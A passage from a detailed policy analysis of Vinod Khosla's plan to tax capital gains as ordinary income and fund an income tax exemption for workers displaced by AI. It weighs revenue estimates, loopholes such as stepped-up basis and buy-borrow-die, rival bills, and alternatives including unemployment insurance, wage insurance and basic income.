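| 3.7% | $1.22 trillion | $208 billion | $100 billion | $17 billion |
| 8.7% | $2.87 trillion | $488 billion | $235 billion | $39 billion |

The plan could raise $400 billion in a year as strong as 2021, but only if investors hardly responded to the higher tax. The government would also need a way to cover the shortfall in weaker years, because the cost of the income tax exemption would not fall with share prices. A recession could make the problem worse under the June plan, since more people might lose their jobs and need help while investors had fewer gains to tax.

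Khosla expects AI to increase the returns to capital, which would increase the gains available to tax. With an elasticity of 0.34, his plan would raise $400 billion a year if investors would otherwise realize about $4.9 trillion of gains, three and a half times the amount projected for 2025. With the official elasticity of 0.68, they would have to realize nearly $30 trillion, almost as much as the US economy produces in a year.

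## Which other tax breaks would have to go?

A higher capital gains rate probably wouldn't raise much money unless Congress also ended stepped-up basis, the rule that erases the income tax on a gain when the owner dies. Khosla's "few other tweaks" don't clearly include that change. He named loss carryovers, master limited partnerships and tax-free borrowing against assets. Taxing the borrowing might raise $10 billion to $15 billion a year, and he has given no figures for the other two.

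### A founder with $100 million of shares

Suppose a founder's shares have risen from $1 million to $100 million, a gain of $99 million. The income tax depends far more on whether the founder sells than on the rate:

| What the founder does | Income tax at today's top rate (23.8%) | Income tax at ordinary rates (40.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sells all the shares | $23.6 million | $40.4 million |
| Borrows against the shares and leaves them to heirs | $0 | $0 |

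A higher rate alone would therefore increase the reward for never selling from $23.6 million to $40.4 million.

Borrowing lets the founder spend money in the meantime. To get $20 million from the shares, the founder must sell $26.2 million worth and pay $6.2 million in tax. A bank might instead lend the $20 million, with the shares as security. CALI's law textbook *Basic Income Tax 2019-2020* explains that a loan is not taxable income because the borrower has to pay it back. When the founder dies, stepped-up basis lets the heirs sell enough shares to repay the bank without owing income tax.

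The founder pays interest on the loan but keeps shares that may keep rising. If the loan and its interest run for 20 years, borrowing leaves the heirs better off if the interest rate is less than about 1.4 percentage points above the shares' yearly growth. If gains were taxed at ordinary income tax rates, the founder would have to sell $33.6 million of shares to get $20 million, and borrowing would be better even at an interest rate 2.6 points above the shares' growth.

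The estate tax, a separate tax of up to 40% on what people leave at death, reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Married couples can leave $30 million free of it, according to *How to Tax the Ultrarich* (Galle, 2026), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Without tax planning, the founder's family would owe $28 million in estate tax on $100 million of shares. If the founder sold the shares first, the tax on the sale at today's rate and the estate tax would total $42.1 million. Holding the shares would therefore save $14.1 million, or $24.2 million if the sale were taxed at ordinary rates. Many families would owe less estate tax, because good tax lawyers can use the exemption to protect as much as $300 million, according to Galle.

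Defenders of stepped-up basis argue that it prevents the government from taxing the same asset twice. Tax Foundation's *Replace the estate tax with capital gains taxation at death* makes this point while examining a plan to end both the estate tax and stepped-up basis. But a founder who sells shortly before death can already owe both capital gains tax and estate tax, so the current rules favor people who hold their assets until they die.

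### Taxing the loans

This strategy is known as "buy, borrow, die". According to Heath's *Taxing "Borrow" in "Buy/Borrow/Die"* (2024), the law professor Edward McCaffery identified it in 2012. In the tax journal Tax Notes, Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow argue that when Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, borrowed against his stock to buy a Hawaiian island, he used his gains just as if he had sold the shares. Most people in their national survey supported taxing the rich when they borrow against assets that have risen in value.

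It isn't clear which loans Khosla wants to tax. The February post that TechSpot reproduced refers to "tax free borrowing to invest", which might not cover a loan to buy an island. Lichtenberg reports that the technology investor Dave Friedberg has suggested charging capital gains tax whenever someone borrows against untaxed gains. That would remove most of the advantage of borrowing against assets over selling them.

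A tax on the loan itself would be simpler, but at low rates the founder would still borrow rather than sell. Arnold Ventures' *Imposing an excise tax on buy borrow die transactions* cites an estimate by the Bipartisan Policy Center and the Tax Foundation that an 8% tax would raise $100 billion. The Budget Lab at Yale estimates $102 billion to $147 billion for versions that cover more borrowing. These are presumably ten-year totals, as such estimates usually are. If the 8% applied to the whole $20 million loan, the founder would owe $1.6 million, compared with $6.2 million in tax for selling today and $13.6 million for selling at ordinary rates.

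Most untaxed gains don't involve a loan. Tax Policy Center's *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'* argues that taxing loans would reach only a small share of the gains that the rich accumulate. Bloomberg Government's *The Real Capital Gains Tax Loophole Isn't Borrowing—It's Dying* (2025) cites University of Michigan research that similarly found that the wealthy mostly hold their assets until death. Someone with a large salary or dividends may not need to borrow. Galle adds that a tax on borrowing could face a constitutional challenge because courts might not regard a loan as income.

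### Loss carryovers

Investors who lose money on one asset can subtract the loss from gains on others. If losses exceed gains, they can deduct up to $3,000 a year from other income, such as wages, and carry the rest into later years until they have used it up.

Khosla wrote in his June article that carryovers protect "asset holders who need no protection", but they also help small investors. Someone who loses $30,000 in a market crash and has no gains can deduct $3,000 a year for ten years. Without carryovers, that person could deduct only the first $3,000.

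Ending carryovers would also tax some people who made no money overall. Suppose an investor loses $5 million on one startup in 2029 and gains $5 million on another in 2030. With a carryover, the investor would owe almost nothing, but without one, the tax on the 2030 gain would be $2.04 million at a 40.8% rate. This would make risky investments less attractive, since the government would take a share of the gains but ignore many of the losses. Investors who could sell both stakes in the same year would avoid the extra tax, so the change would raise less revenue.

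Some investors do create losses to save tax. In "tax-loss harvesting", they sell shares that have fallen and immediately buy similar ones, so they can claim a loss while staying in the market. Fees can reduce the savings. Elm Wealth's *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul* (2026) finds that in an elaborate version that uses borrowed money, a typical investor's fees are more than half the tax they are trying to avoid.

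Other losses are mostly artificial. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a family trust that reported a loss of about $102.6 million for 1999 on transactions that had cost it about $200,000. The trust then carried the unused loss into 2000 and 2001. Congress could act against artificial losses like this one without ending carryovers for real losses.

Companies can carry losses forward too. Ending that rule would hurt startups, which often lose money for years before making a profit. Khosla's reference to "asset holders" suggests he means investors' losses, but he hasn't said so.

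### Master limited partnerships

Master limited partnerships pay no corporate income tax. Their investors owe tax on their share of the profit instead, but they can often put off much of it because deductions for wear on pipelines and other equipment offset the profit, according to The College Investor, a personal-finance site.

Suppose an investor pays $100 for a stake and receives $8 a year in cash. Each year, deductions shelter $6 of that from tax and reduce the investor's basis by the same amount. After ten years the basis is $40, and selling the stake for $100 would produce a taxable gain of $60. If the investor dies first, the heirs' basis goes back up to $100 and nobody pays income tax on the $60. Stepped-up basis therefore makes this break more valuable too.

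Khosla's main proposal would give businesses more reason to become partnerships. When an ordinary company earns $100 and pays out what is left after corporate tax, the company and a top-bracket shareholder together owe about $40. That total would rise to about $53 if dividends lost their lower tax rate, while a partnership's investors would still owe at most about $41 on the same $100. Congress already limits which publicly traded businesses can avoid the corporate tax. Even if Congress ended the exemption for all publicly traded partnerships, private ones would keep the advantage.

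### How much would ending stepped-up basis raise?

Ending stepped-up basis would raise money in two ways. The government would collect tax on gains that now escape it, and investors would have less reason to hold on to their assets when the capital gains rate goes up.

In 2019, the Penn Wharton Budget Model estimated that a 33% tax rate on capital gains would raise the most revenue under current law, but that a 42% rate would do so without stepped-up basis. Ricco assumed in *The Revenue-Maximizing Capital Gains Tax Rate* that ending stepped-up basis would make investors 20% less responsive to the tax rate, a judgment based on research and conversations with tax lawyers. Nobody has measured the effect, because the tax treatment of gains at death has changed too little to study.

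Khosla's plan would bring the average tax rate on an extra dollar of gains to about 38%, above 33% but below 42%. Under Ricco's assumptions and the $1.387 trillion of gains projected for 2025, the plan would raise about $24 billion a year with stepped-up basis and $58 billion without it.

Taxing inherited gains would raise another $197 billion to $536 billion over ten years, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates cited in Bloomberg Government's *Increasingly Automated World Demands Modern, Fairer Tax Code*. The lower figure appears to be for carryover basis, under which heirs take over the original owner's tax basis (generally the purchase price) and pay tax when they sell. In an example from Brookings' *Taxing the angel of death*, a person buys an asset for $100, it is worth $300 when they die, and the heir sells it for $350. The heir's taxable gain would be $250, compared with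 $50 today. Congress enacted carryover basis in 1976 but repealed it in 1980, before it took effect.

The higher figure, about $54 billion a year, is probably for taxing the gain at death. Taxing the same gains at ordinary rates might raise as much as $92 billion. Adding the $58 billion gives roughly $110 billion to $150 billion a year, although the two estimates may overlap. That would pay for between a quarter and a half of an exemption that stops abruptly at $100,000, but it is far below Khosla's $400 billion.

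Total untaxed gains are much larger than these estimates suggest. Campbell, Robbins and Wylde (2024) estimate in *The Distribution of Capital Gains in the United States* that Americans' assets gained $116 trillion in value from 1954 to 2021, and that less than 20% of this appeared on tax returns. Using tax records from 2002 to 2021, they also find that 45.3% of gains after inflation went to the 1% of people with the highest incomes.

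But the government could not simply tax the other 80%. The $116 trillion includes gains in pension funds and on homes, which the law largely exempts, and gains on assets that people may still sell. It also includes increases that only kept up with inflation. The Congressional Research Service estimates that investors realize about 61% of their gains, a higher share partly because the estimate leaves out homes and pensions.

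### Two plans that would tax the founder

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Equal Tax Act (S. 4122) in March 2026. It would tax investment income at ordinary rates and add a tax at death, but mostly for the rich. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986*, long-term gains and dividends would keep their lower rates until a taxpayer's total taxable income reached $1 million. A retiree living on $60,000 of gains would still owe nothing.

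The bill would treat most gifts and bequests as sales. If the founder died holding the $100 million of shares, the first $1 million of the gain would be exempt and the tax on the remaining $98 million would be about $40 million, nearly as much as if the founder had sold. Assets that pass to a spouse or a charity would be exempt at that point. Heirs could take up to five years to pay the tax on shares in a private company, with interest, so they would not need to find a buyer immediately.

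Markey's bill would also limit a break for property investors, who can now put off tax by exchanging one building for another. They could defer no more than $500,000 of gains a year and $1 million in total, except for farming and some similar exchanges.

The founder could still gain by waiting under Markey's bill, because tax due in 20 years costs less than the same tax today. Galle's Roosevelt Institute plan, the Fair Share Tax, would remove that advantage by adding interest. Each household's first $15 million of lifetime gains would be tax-free. Above that, owners would pay when they sold, and they would owe what a 23.8% tax on each year's gain would have cost them, plus interest at the asset's own growth rate.

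Suppose the founder's shares grew steadily from $1 million to $100 million over 20 years. The gain would pass the $15 million exemption after about 12 years. If the founder would have sold shares to pay an annual tax, the bill at sale, including interest, would be about $33 million. Without interest, a 23.8% tax on the gain above $15 million would be $20 million. Charging interest for the delay can therefore raise the bill by more than half without changing the tax rate.

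Heirs would take over the debt along with the shares. They would also owe a 40% tax on inherited property above $15 million, which would replace the estate tax. Galle designed the plan to collect most of its tax at sale partly because the Supreme Court might reject an annual tax on unsold gains. But much of the money could arrive years later, whereas Khosla's exemption would cost the government money immediately. To collect some of it sooner, the plan would let owners pay early, with no interest charge in the first two years.

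### Tax breaks for venture investors

The exclusion for small-business stock is especially valuable to startup founders and their early investors. Some founders can sell $10 million of stock without owing any federal tax, according to FitzGerald's *Why Startup Founders Can Sell $10 Million in Stock and Owe Zero* (2026). The company and the shares have to meet conditions, including a minimum holding period. Galle notes that the 2025 tax law made the break more widely available.

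Taxing gains at ordinary rates would leave this exclusion in place and make it worth more, because the excluded gains never enter taxable income. Excluding $10 million of the gain would save the founder $2.4 million today and $4.1 million at ordinary rates. ITEP's *Section 1202 'QSBS' Tax Giveaway Is Draining State and Local Revenues* estimates that the exclusion also costs 33 states and the District of Columbia $4.1 billion over five years.

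Founders can also put early shares into a Roth IRA, a retirement account whose growth is normally free of income tax. Campbell and colleagues list this among the common ways of avoiding tax on gains, along with borrowing and holding assets until death. A higher capital gains rate would not apply to these shares either.

Khosla's plan doesn't mention carried interest, fund managers' share of their investors' profits, but it would largely end its tax advantage. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson argues in AVC's *Capital Gains, Carried Interest, and Ordinary Income* that a single rate for all income would make the loophole irrelevant.

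Axios' *The carried interest taxation debate just changed* (2026) cites a Budget Lab at Yale estimate that changing the treatment of carried interest could raise more than $100 billion over ten years. *The Carried Interest Tax Loophole Is Even Bigger Than We Thought* (Valdés Viera, 2026) reports that a narrower bill from Senator Ron Wyden would raise $87.7 billion, almost 40% more than an earlier congressional estimate. Most of this money would not be extra revenue for Khosla's plan, because estimates of taxing all capital gains like wages already include carried interest.

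If only carried interest were taxed at ordinary rates, managers could easily avoid the increase by earning capital gains in other ways. In 2016, Keith Rabois, then a partner at Khosla Ventures, said he would quit if Congress reclassified carried interest as ordinary income, according to Fortune's *Venture capitalist threatens to quit if taxes are raised* (2016). He planned to invest his own money or advise startups in exchange for shares, and the gains would still have qualified for the lower rate. Khosla's plan would tax those gains at ordinary rates too.

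Khosla's June article doesn't mention carried interest or small-business stock. His phrase "All income is ordinary income" is consistent with ending the tax advantage of carried interest, but it doesn't make clear whether he would tax gains that the law now excludes from income, such as those on some small-business stock.

### Homes and family farms

Khosla's carve-out for people selling their main home resembles a tax break already in the law. Equitable Growth's *New research finds capital gains are highly concentrated and hardly taxed* notes that a single homeowner can exclude the first $250,000 of the gain. A married couple can usually exclude $500,000. If Khosla only means to keep those limits, his carve-out would cost nothing compared with current law. Homeowners with larger gains would still pay more than they do now. For example, a couple with a $700,000 gain would owe tax at ordinary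 rates on $200,000 of it.

A farm exemption is harder to design because Congress would have to decide which farms are "legitimate". Markey's bill, one possible model, would exempt the first $1 million of anyone's gains at death, plus half of any further gain on land that the heirs keep using for a family farm or business for ten years. Heirs to farmland with a $5 million gain would owe tax on $2 million. If they stopped farming early, they would have to repay part of the saving.

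If stepped-up basis remained, farm families could avoid income tax on their gains by leaving the land to their children, so Khosla's farm exemption would mainly help farmers who sell during their lifetime.

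## Would it help people who lose their jobs to AI?

The exemption would give nothing to people who lose their jobs to AI and have no other income, because they already owe no income tax. Khosla's June version would pay displaced workers first, but someone would have to decide which layoffs AI caused. The United States tried a similar approach for workers who lost their jobs to imports, and most of them never got help.

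### Four workers

The table compares four single people without children at 2026 rates, using the $100,000 limit Khosla gave in March. It includes only the worker's half of payroll tax. The exemption would not change the payroll tax or the credits.

| | Income tax now | Income tax with the exemption | Payroll tax | Refundable credits | Gain from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $25,000 | $890 | $0 | $1,913 | $0 | $890 |
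| Earns $80,000 and keeps the job | $8,770 | $0 | $6,120 | $0 | $8,770 |
| Same worker after a full year without work | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Same worker in a new job at $45,000 | $3,220 | $0 | $3,443 | $0 | $3,220 |

The worker who keeps the $80,000 job would gain the most from the exemption. Moving to the $45,000 job cuts take-home pay by about $26,800 a year under current law, and the exemption would restore 12% of that.

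Having children doesn't change the result much. The earned income credit and the refundable part of the child credit both depend on earnings, so a parent with no income all year gets neither. A parent of two in the $45,000 job already owes no income tax after child credits. Chuck Marr of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, made a similar criticism of the two Senate bills. He told CBS News that credits often help low-income families more than larger deductions do.

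Some people without jobs would benefit, because the income tax applies to a whole year's income, and often a whole household's. A single worker who earned $40,000 before a layoff in June, and had no other income that year, would save $2,620. A couple would save $2,840 if one spouse lost a job and the other still earned $60,000.

### The case for cutting the tax anyway

AI may push more people into lower-paid jobs than out of work, as seems to have happened to many former call center workers. The exemption would raise take-home pay in a $45,000 job by 8.4%. Workers wouldn't have to apply for it or prove why they lost their old jobs.

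The exemption would also let someone who took the $45,000 job keep about $41,600 of it instead of $38,300. That could persuade some people to take a job sooner, but it wouldn't help those who get no offers.

The exemption would do less to stop employers from replacing people. A worker with an $80,000 salary costs an employer $86,120 including payroll tax, and the exemption would not change that unless wages fell. Even if the employer kept the worker's whole tax cut by lowering wages, it could reduce the salary only to about $70,500 without reducing the worker's take-home pay. That wouldn't save the job if software could do it for a few thousand dollars a year.

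Khosla's main argument for a broad tax cut is political. In his June article, he suggests that a presidential candidate could use the plan to "energise a frightened voter base", and a popular tax cut might help pass less popular measures, such as the levy on AI.

Some evidence suggests that helping displaced workers affects how people vote, but it comes from targeted aid rather than a broad tax cut. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes Yotam Margalit's research on the 2004 election, which found that job losses to foreign competition reduced votes for the president's party more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the government had refused aid to a greater share of workers.

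### Which layoffs did AI cause?

Under the June version, the worker who spent a year without a job could receive a payment even though they owed no tax, but only if someone decided that AI had affected their job.

Employers have blamed AI for job cuts more often in announcements than in notices to New York State. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file notices of large layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, according to the National Law Review. In roughly the first year, 162 employers filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none of them blamed AI, Government Technology reported. Nationally, employers attributed almost 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. At that rate, employers in New York would have attributed about 1,300 of the layoffs to AI.

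Employers now blame AI much more often when they announce job cuts. They attributed 142,393 cuts to it from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The November count was more than 16 times October's. AI's actual effect on jobs is unlikely to have grown that much in a month, so these announcements would be a poor basis for deciding who gets paid.

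Offering money would change employers' answers again, because a company could blame AI to get its departing staff a larger payment at no cost to itself. Even an honest employer might struggle to answer, since a layoff can have several causes. Bunn and Muresiano (2026) note in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the companies announcing large AI layoffs were often in financial trouble.

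AI also harms some people who are never laid off. A freelance illustrator may gradually lose clients. Young workers seem to have been hurt most so far, but a graduate who can't find a first job has no lost income to replace.

### What happened to workers hurt by imports

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to help people who lost their jobs as the country lowered its tariffs. To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and officials approved none of the 26 applications filed in the first six years, according to Leibenluft.

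A 1974 law relaxed the test. A group of laid-off workers, or their union or employer on their behalf, could petition the Department of Labor. The department investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Workers who qualified could get training, extra weeks of income support and help finding a job.

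The looser wording still left officials a lot of discretion. They approved 81% of claims in 1980, but less than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached only a small share of the workers it was meant for. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the program covered only about 130,000 workers a year. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) found that only about half of eligible workers received a significant service, such as training or income support. Those who took part often started months or years after their layoff.

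Studies disagree about how much the program helped participants. D'Amico and Schochet found that over four years, participants had lower total income than similar unemployed workers, even including the program's payments, because they spent so long in training instead of working. But many finished training during the deep recession that began in late 2007, and four years may be too short to see the full benefit.

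Hyman's later study, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, followed workers for longer and found large gains. Some government investigators approved petitions much more often than others, and workers didn't choose their investigator, so Hyman could compare similar people who did and didn't get help. Leibenluft reports that those who retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 while in training.

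Hyman's method gives better evidence about training than comparing people who may have differed in other ways. It also shows how arbitrary the eligibility test was, because a worker's chance of getting help depended partly on which investigator handled the petition.

The program stopped accepting new workers in July 2022 because Congress did not renew it. By March 2025, petitions covering 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

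Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder than proving that imports did. Trade statistics show when foreign furniture replaces American furniture, but no public record shows that a company now uses AI to write its advertisements.

The government could avoid investigating each layoff by automatically covering everyone who loses a job in a high-risk occupation, as Leibenluft suggests. It would then have to predict which occupations AI will affect. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, the economist Martha Gimbel uses radiology as an example of how such predictions can be wrong. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that nobody should train as a radiologist anymore, but the profession is now more popular than ever.

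### Help that doesn't depend on the cause

Other kinds of support wouldn't require the government to decide whether AI caused a layoff. The table shows what a single worker who earned $80,000 would receive in the first year, before tax on any benefits. The figures are based on unemployment insurance that replaces half of wages for 26 weeks, wage insurance on TAA's terms but open to workers of all ages, and a basic income of $1,000 a month.

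| | Keeps the job | No work for a year | New job at $45,000 right away | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla's exemption | $8,770 | $0 | $3,220 | $300 billion to $400 billion a year |
| Unemployment insurance | $0 | $20,000 | $0 | $20 billion per million people out of work |
| Wage insurance | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | Up to $10 billion per million people, before savings |
| Basic income | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | About $3.2 trillion a year |

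**Unemployment insurance** already exists in every state and covers people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Gimbel prefers it to "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" because nobody knows which workers AI will affect. Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation, who oppose special taxes on AI, would also rather improve unemployment insurance than create a fund for AI layoffs.

The current system is much less generous than the table assumes. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. At half pay, 12 weeks would give the $80,000 worker about $9,200. The system usually excludes freelancers and many new graduates. In 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75% of unemployed people who might have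 qualified didn't apply.

Longer unemployment benefits could help if people need more time to change careers. They may also encourage some people to delay taking a job, but the AI company Anthropic (2026) cites research showing that extended benefits did little to discourage job searches during the 2007–2009 recession and the pandemic.

Unemployment insurance works less well if the jobs never come back, because benefits run out and recipients have to keep looking for work. A reader of Gimbel's article argued that fixing this would mean dropping the time limit and the requirements to look for work and to have worked before, which would turn the program into a universal basic income.

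**Wage insurance** pays people part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half the gap for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. The worker who moves from $80,000 to $45,000 loses $35,000 a year. Half of that is $17,500, so the payments would reach the limit in about seven months.

American evidence for wage insurance is encouraging. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age at which eligibility begins. Rules for disability benefits also change at that age, so they subtracted the difference between the same age groups at companies whose petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance had failed. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the next two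 years. It also raised total earnings over four years by more than $18,000, compared with the roughly $68,600 earned by workers just too young to qualify.

Most of the extra earnings came from workers finding jobs sooner. Higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments more than covered the program's cost. Trials in Canada and Germany found weaker or unclear effects, but few people used those programs, partly because of restrictive rules such as Canada's requirement that workers find a full-time job within 26 weeks. None of these programs tested what would happen if millions of people competed for the same jobs.

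**A universal basic income** would reach everyone, including graduates who never find a first job. According to City AM, Khosla believes AI will eventually make one necessary. The main obstacle is the cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than the income tax raises. Khosla's $400 billion would give each of them about $120 a month.

In a trial that OpenAI's Sam Altman helped fund, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked about one to two fewer hours a week than people who received $50 a month. The result suggests most people wouldn't stop working, but a temporary payment to a few people can't show how a permanent one for everyone would affect wages, prices or taxes.

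Anthropic suggests basing the kind of support on the unemployment rate, with wage insurance at about 5% and longer unemployment benefits at about 10%. It mentions a basic income only as a possibility if unemployment exceeds historical peaks. OpenAI has also proposed benefits that expand automatically. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

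### How far would $400 billion go?

If Khosla's tax change raised $400 billion a year and all of it went to displaced workers in equal shares, each would receive:

| Displaced workers | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|
| 192,000 (a year of AI job losses at Goldman Sachs' estimated rate) | $2.1 million |
| 1 million | $400,000 |
| 5 million | $80,000 |
| 10 million | $40,000 |
| 16 million (one in ten jobs) | $25,000 |
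| 40 million (one in four jobs) | $10,000 |
| 102 million (64% of jobs, if Khosla's forecast meant that many layoffs) | $3,900 |

At the current pace of job losses, the money would be far more than enough. Replacing half of an $80,000 salary for 192,000 people would cost $7.7 billion, leaving almost all of the $400 billion for refunds. Paying 10 million people the same $40,000 each would use all of it. If none of those 10 million found other work, unemployment would rise to about 10%, as in a severe recession. But the tax change would probably raise at most $160 billion, enough to pay only 4 million people $40,000 each.

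The number of recipients also depends on how long payments last. If 1 million people lost their jobs each year and each received payments for five years, the program would be supporting 5 million people by the end of the fifth year.

The full income tax refund would cost about $150 billion, and it would shrink if more than 6.25 million displaced workers received $40,000 each. The voters Khosla hopes to attract with the refund would then have a reason to want a narrow definition of an AI layoff. Leibenluft argues that TAA's designers and officials spent more effort keeping the wrong workers out than getting the right ones in, and pressure from those voters could lead the people designing and running Khosla's program to do the same.

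If AI eliminated half of the $15 trillion that Khosla says American workers earn, $400 billion would replace about 5% of the lost income. The nearly $1 trillion a year he hopes to have by the late 2030s would replace about 13%.

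## Should capital be taxed more if AI makes it more valuable?

The case for taxing capital more gets stronger if AI makes a small group of owners much richer, and a higher tax may be justified. But raising the capital gains rate is a poor way to do it, because companies already pay tax on their profits before shareholders do, and many owners of AI companies would not pay the higher rate at all.

Khosla's argument has four steps:

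1. Governments set low rates on capital gains to encourage investment when money for it was scarce.
2. That money is no longer scarce.
3. AI will favor capital over labor.
4. The low rates should therefore end.

Khosla said in March that because AI will favor capital, there is "no reason" to tax capital gains differently from ordinary income, Fortune reported. In July he said that the country should "tilt the seesaw towards labour", according to Capital Brief. He acknowledged in a June article, reposted by the site Kritik Bakis, that the country will have to "sacrifice some capitalist efficiency to reduce suffering".

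### Is capital still scarce?

One reason for the low rates was to encourage investment. According to the Tax Foundation, they also partly make up for taxing the same investment income twice, and some people see them as a rough allowance for inflation. The other two reasons would remain even if investors had more money than they could use.

Khosla's claim that capital is plentiful also conflicts with his forecast that AI will raise its returns, because returns usually fall when capital is plentiful. High returns on chips and data centers would mean the economy needs more of them, which is a reason to be careful about discouraging investment.

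*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes an economy in which production needs both physical equipment and thinking. Once AI can do all the thinking, equipment such as computers and robots becomes the bottleneck, and its owners eventually receive almost all income. Capital would therefore be scarce in the future Khosla expects.

They still favor taxing capital or spreading its ownership, because so few people own much of it. They cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. This is a better argument than Khosla's, but their framework deliberately leaves out the details of how people respond to taxes, so it can't show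 how much investment a higher tax would discourage.

### The tax that companies pay first

When a company earns $100 of taxable profit, it owes $21 in corporate tax. If the other $79 raises the value of its shares, a shareholder who sells owes tax on that gain too. The table compares this with $100 that an employer spends on a top-bracket employee, including Medicare tax:

| | Employee's pay | Profit, with gains taxed at 23.8% (today) | Profit, with gains taxed at 40.8% |
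|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the company pays | $1.43 | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| Tax the employee or shareholder pays | $38.79 | $18.80 | $32.23 |
| **Total tax** | **$40.22** | **$39.80** | **$53.23** |

For people in the top bracket, the tax on profits can therefore already be almost the same as the tax on pay. Khosla's change would make the tax on profits $13 higher. To make the two equal again, Congress would have to abolish the corporate tax.

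Many shareholders pay less than this. The Congressional Research Service estimates that tax takes an average of 22.5% of top-bracket shareholders' inflation-adjusted returns, counting gains that people never realize. On that basis, the total tax on $100 of profit is about $39. For someone who holds shares until death, the total is about $31 if the shares pay typical dividends and $21 if they pay none.

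An AI founder can have a large gain before the company earns any profit, because buyers of its shares pay for the profits they expect after corporate tax. If the company later earns those profits, it will owe tax on them, so double taxation is only delayed. Otherwise, only the founder's gain is taxed.

### Inflation and the penalty for selling

Because the tax ignores inflation, a higher rate would take a large part of an investor's real return. The table extends the Congressional Research Service's calculation to ordinary rates, again assuming 2% inflation and a share that pays no dividends:

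| Years held | 23.8% rate (today) | 40.8% rate | 40.8% rate, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 51% | 40% |
| 5 | 26% | 46% | 37% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% | 33% |
| 30 | 12% | 23% | 22% |
| Until death | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ordinary income tax rates, an investor who sold after five years would lose almost half of the real return, in addition to the corporate tax. Adjusting the gain for inflation would reduce the loss to 37%, but Khosla doesn't mention such an adjustment in his June article.

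The higher rate would also make it more expensive to move money from an old business to a new one. This cost matters more if AI makes some new companies far more productive than existing ones. Investors who kept their old shares to avoid the tax would leave the new companies with less money to grow.

### Would people invest less?

The Tax Foundation, which generally opposes higher taxes on investment, estimates that taxing capital gains and dividends at ordinary rates would do little damage to the economy. In its model, the stock of capital and the economy's output are each 0.1% smaller. Employment falls by 64,000 full-time jobs and wages by less than 0.05%.

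The damage is larger relative to the money raised. An output loss of 0.1% is about $33 billion a year in today's economy, more than twice the average of $14 billion a year that the Tax Foundation expects the change to raise in its first decade. The comparison is a little unfair because the output loss is a long-run figure, and revenue would also be higher after the first few years.

Americans' total income would fall by 0.3%, three times as much as output, probably because foreign investors would replace some of the money that Americans stopped saving. Companies could still build factories and data centers, but more of the profit would go abroad.

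Taxes on companies seem to affect investment more directly. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) reports that most studies find a 1% increase in the share of returns a company keeps after tax raises its investment by 0.5% to 1%. One newer study finds an increase of about 1.5%. These studies compare companies that faced different taxes, so they don't show how much total saving would change.

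Startups may be more sensitive to the capital gains rate than large companies, because founders and early investors depend on one big sale. For example, an unmarried engineer might choose between earning $250,000 a year for four years and starting a company with a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million gain. Each choice is worth $1 million on average before tax. After federal tax, the job is worth about $730,000. The startup is worth about $770,000 on average under current tax rates, but about $600,000 if the government taxes gains at ordinary income rates.

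Taxing capital gains at the same rates as wages would still favor taking a job over founding a company, because income tax takes more from one large gain than from the same amount spread over four years. Letting founders average a gain over several years would reduce the difference. Khosla's plan would mainly discourage founders who don't qualify for the small-business stock exclusion and those hoping for much larger gains.

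### Why some economists favored no tax on capital

The best-known argument against taxing returns on saving comes from a 1976 paper by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose two workers earn the same, pay the same income tax and have $10,000 left. One spends it immediately, while the other saves it for 30 years at 5% interest after inflation and can then spend $43,200. If the government takes 40% of the interest each year, the saver ends up with $24,300 instead. The tax penalizes the saver for spending later, although both workers earned the same.

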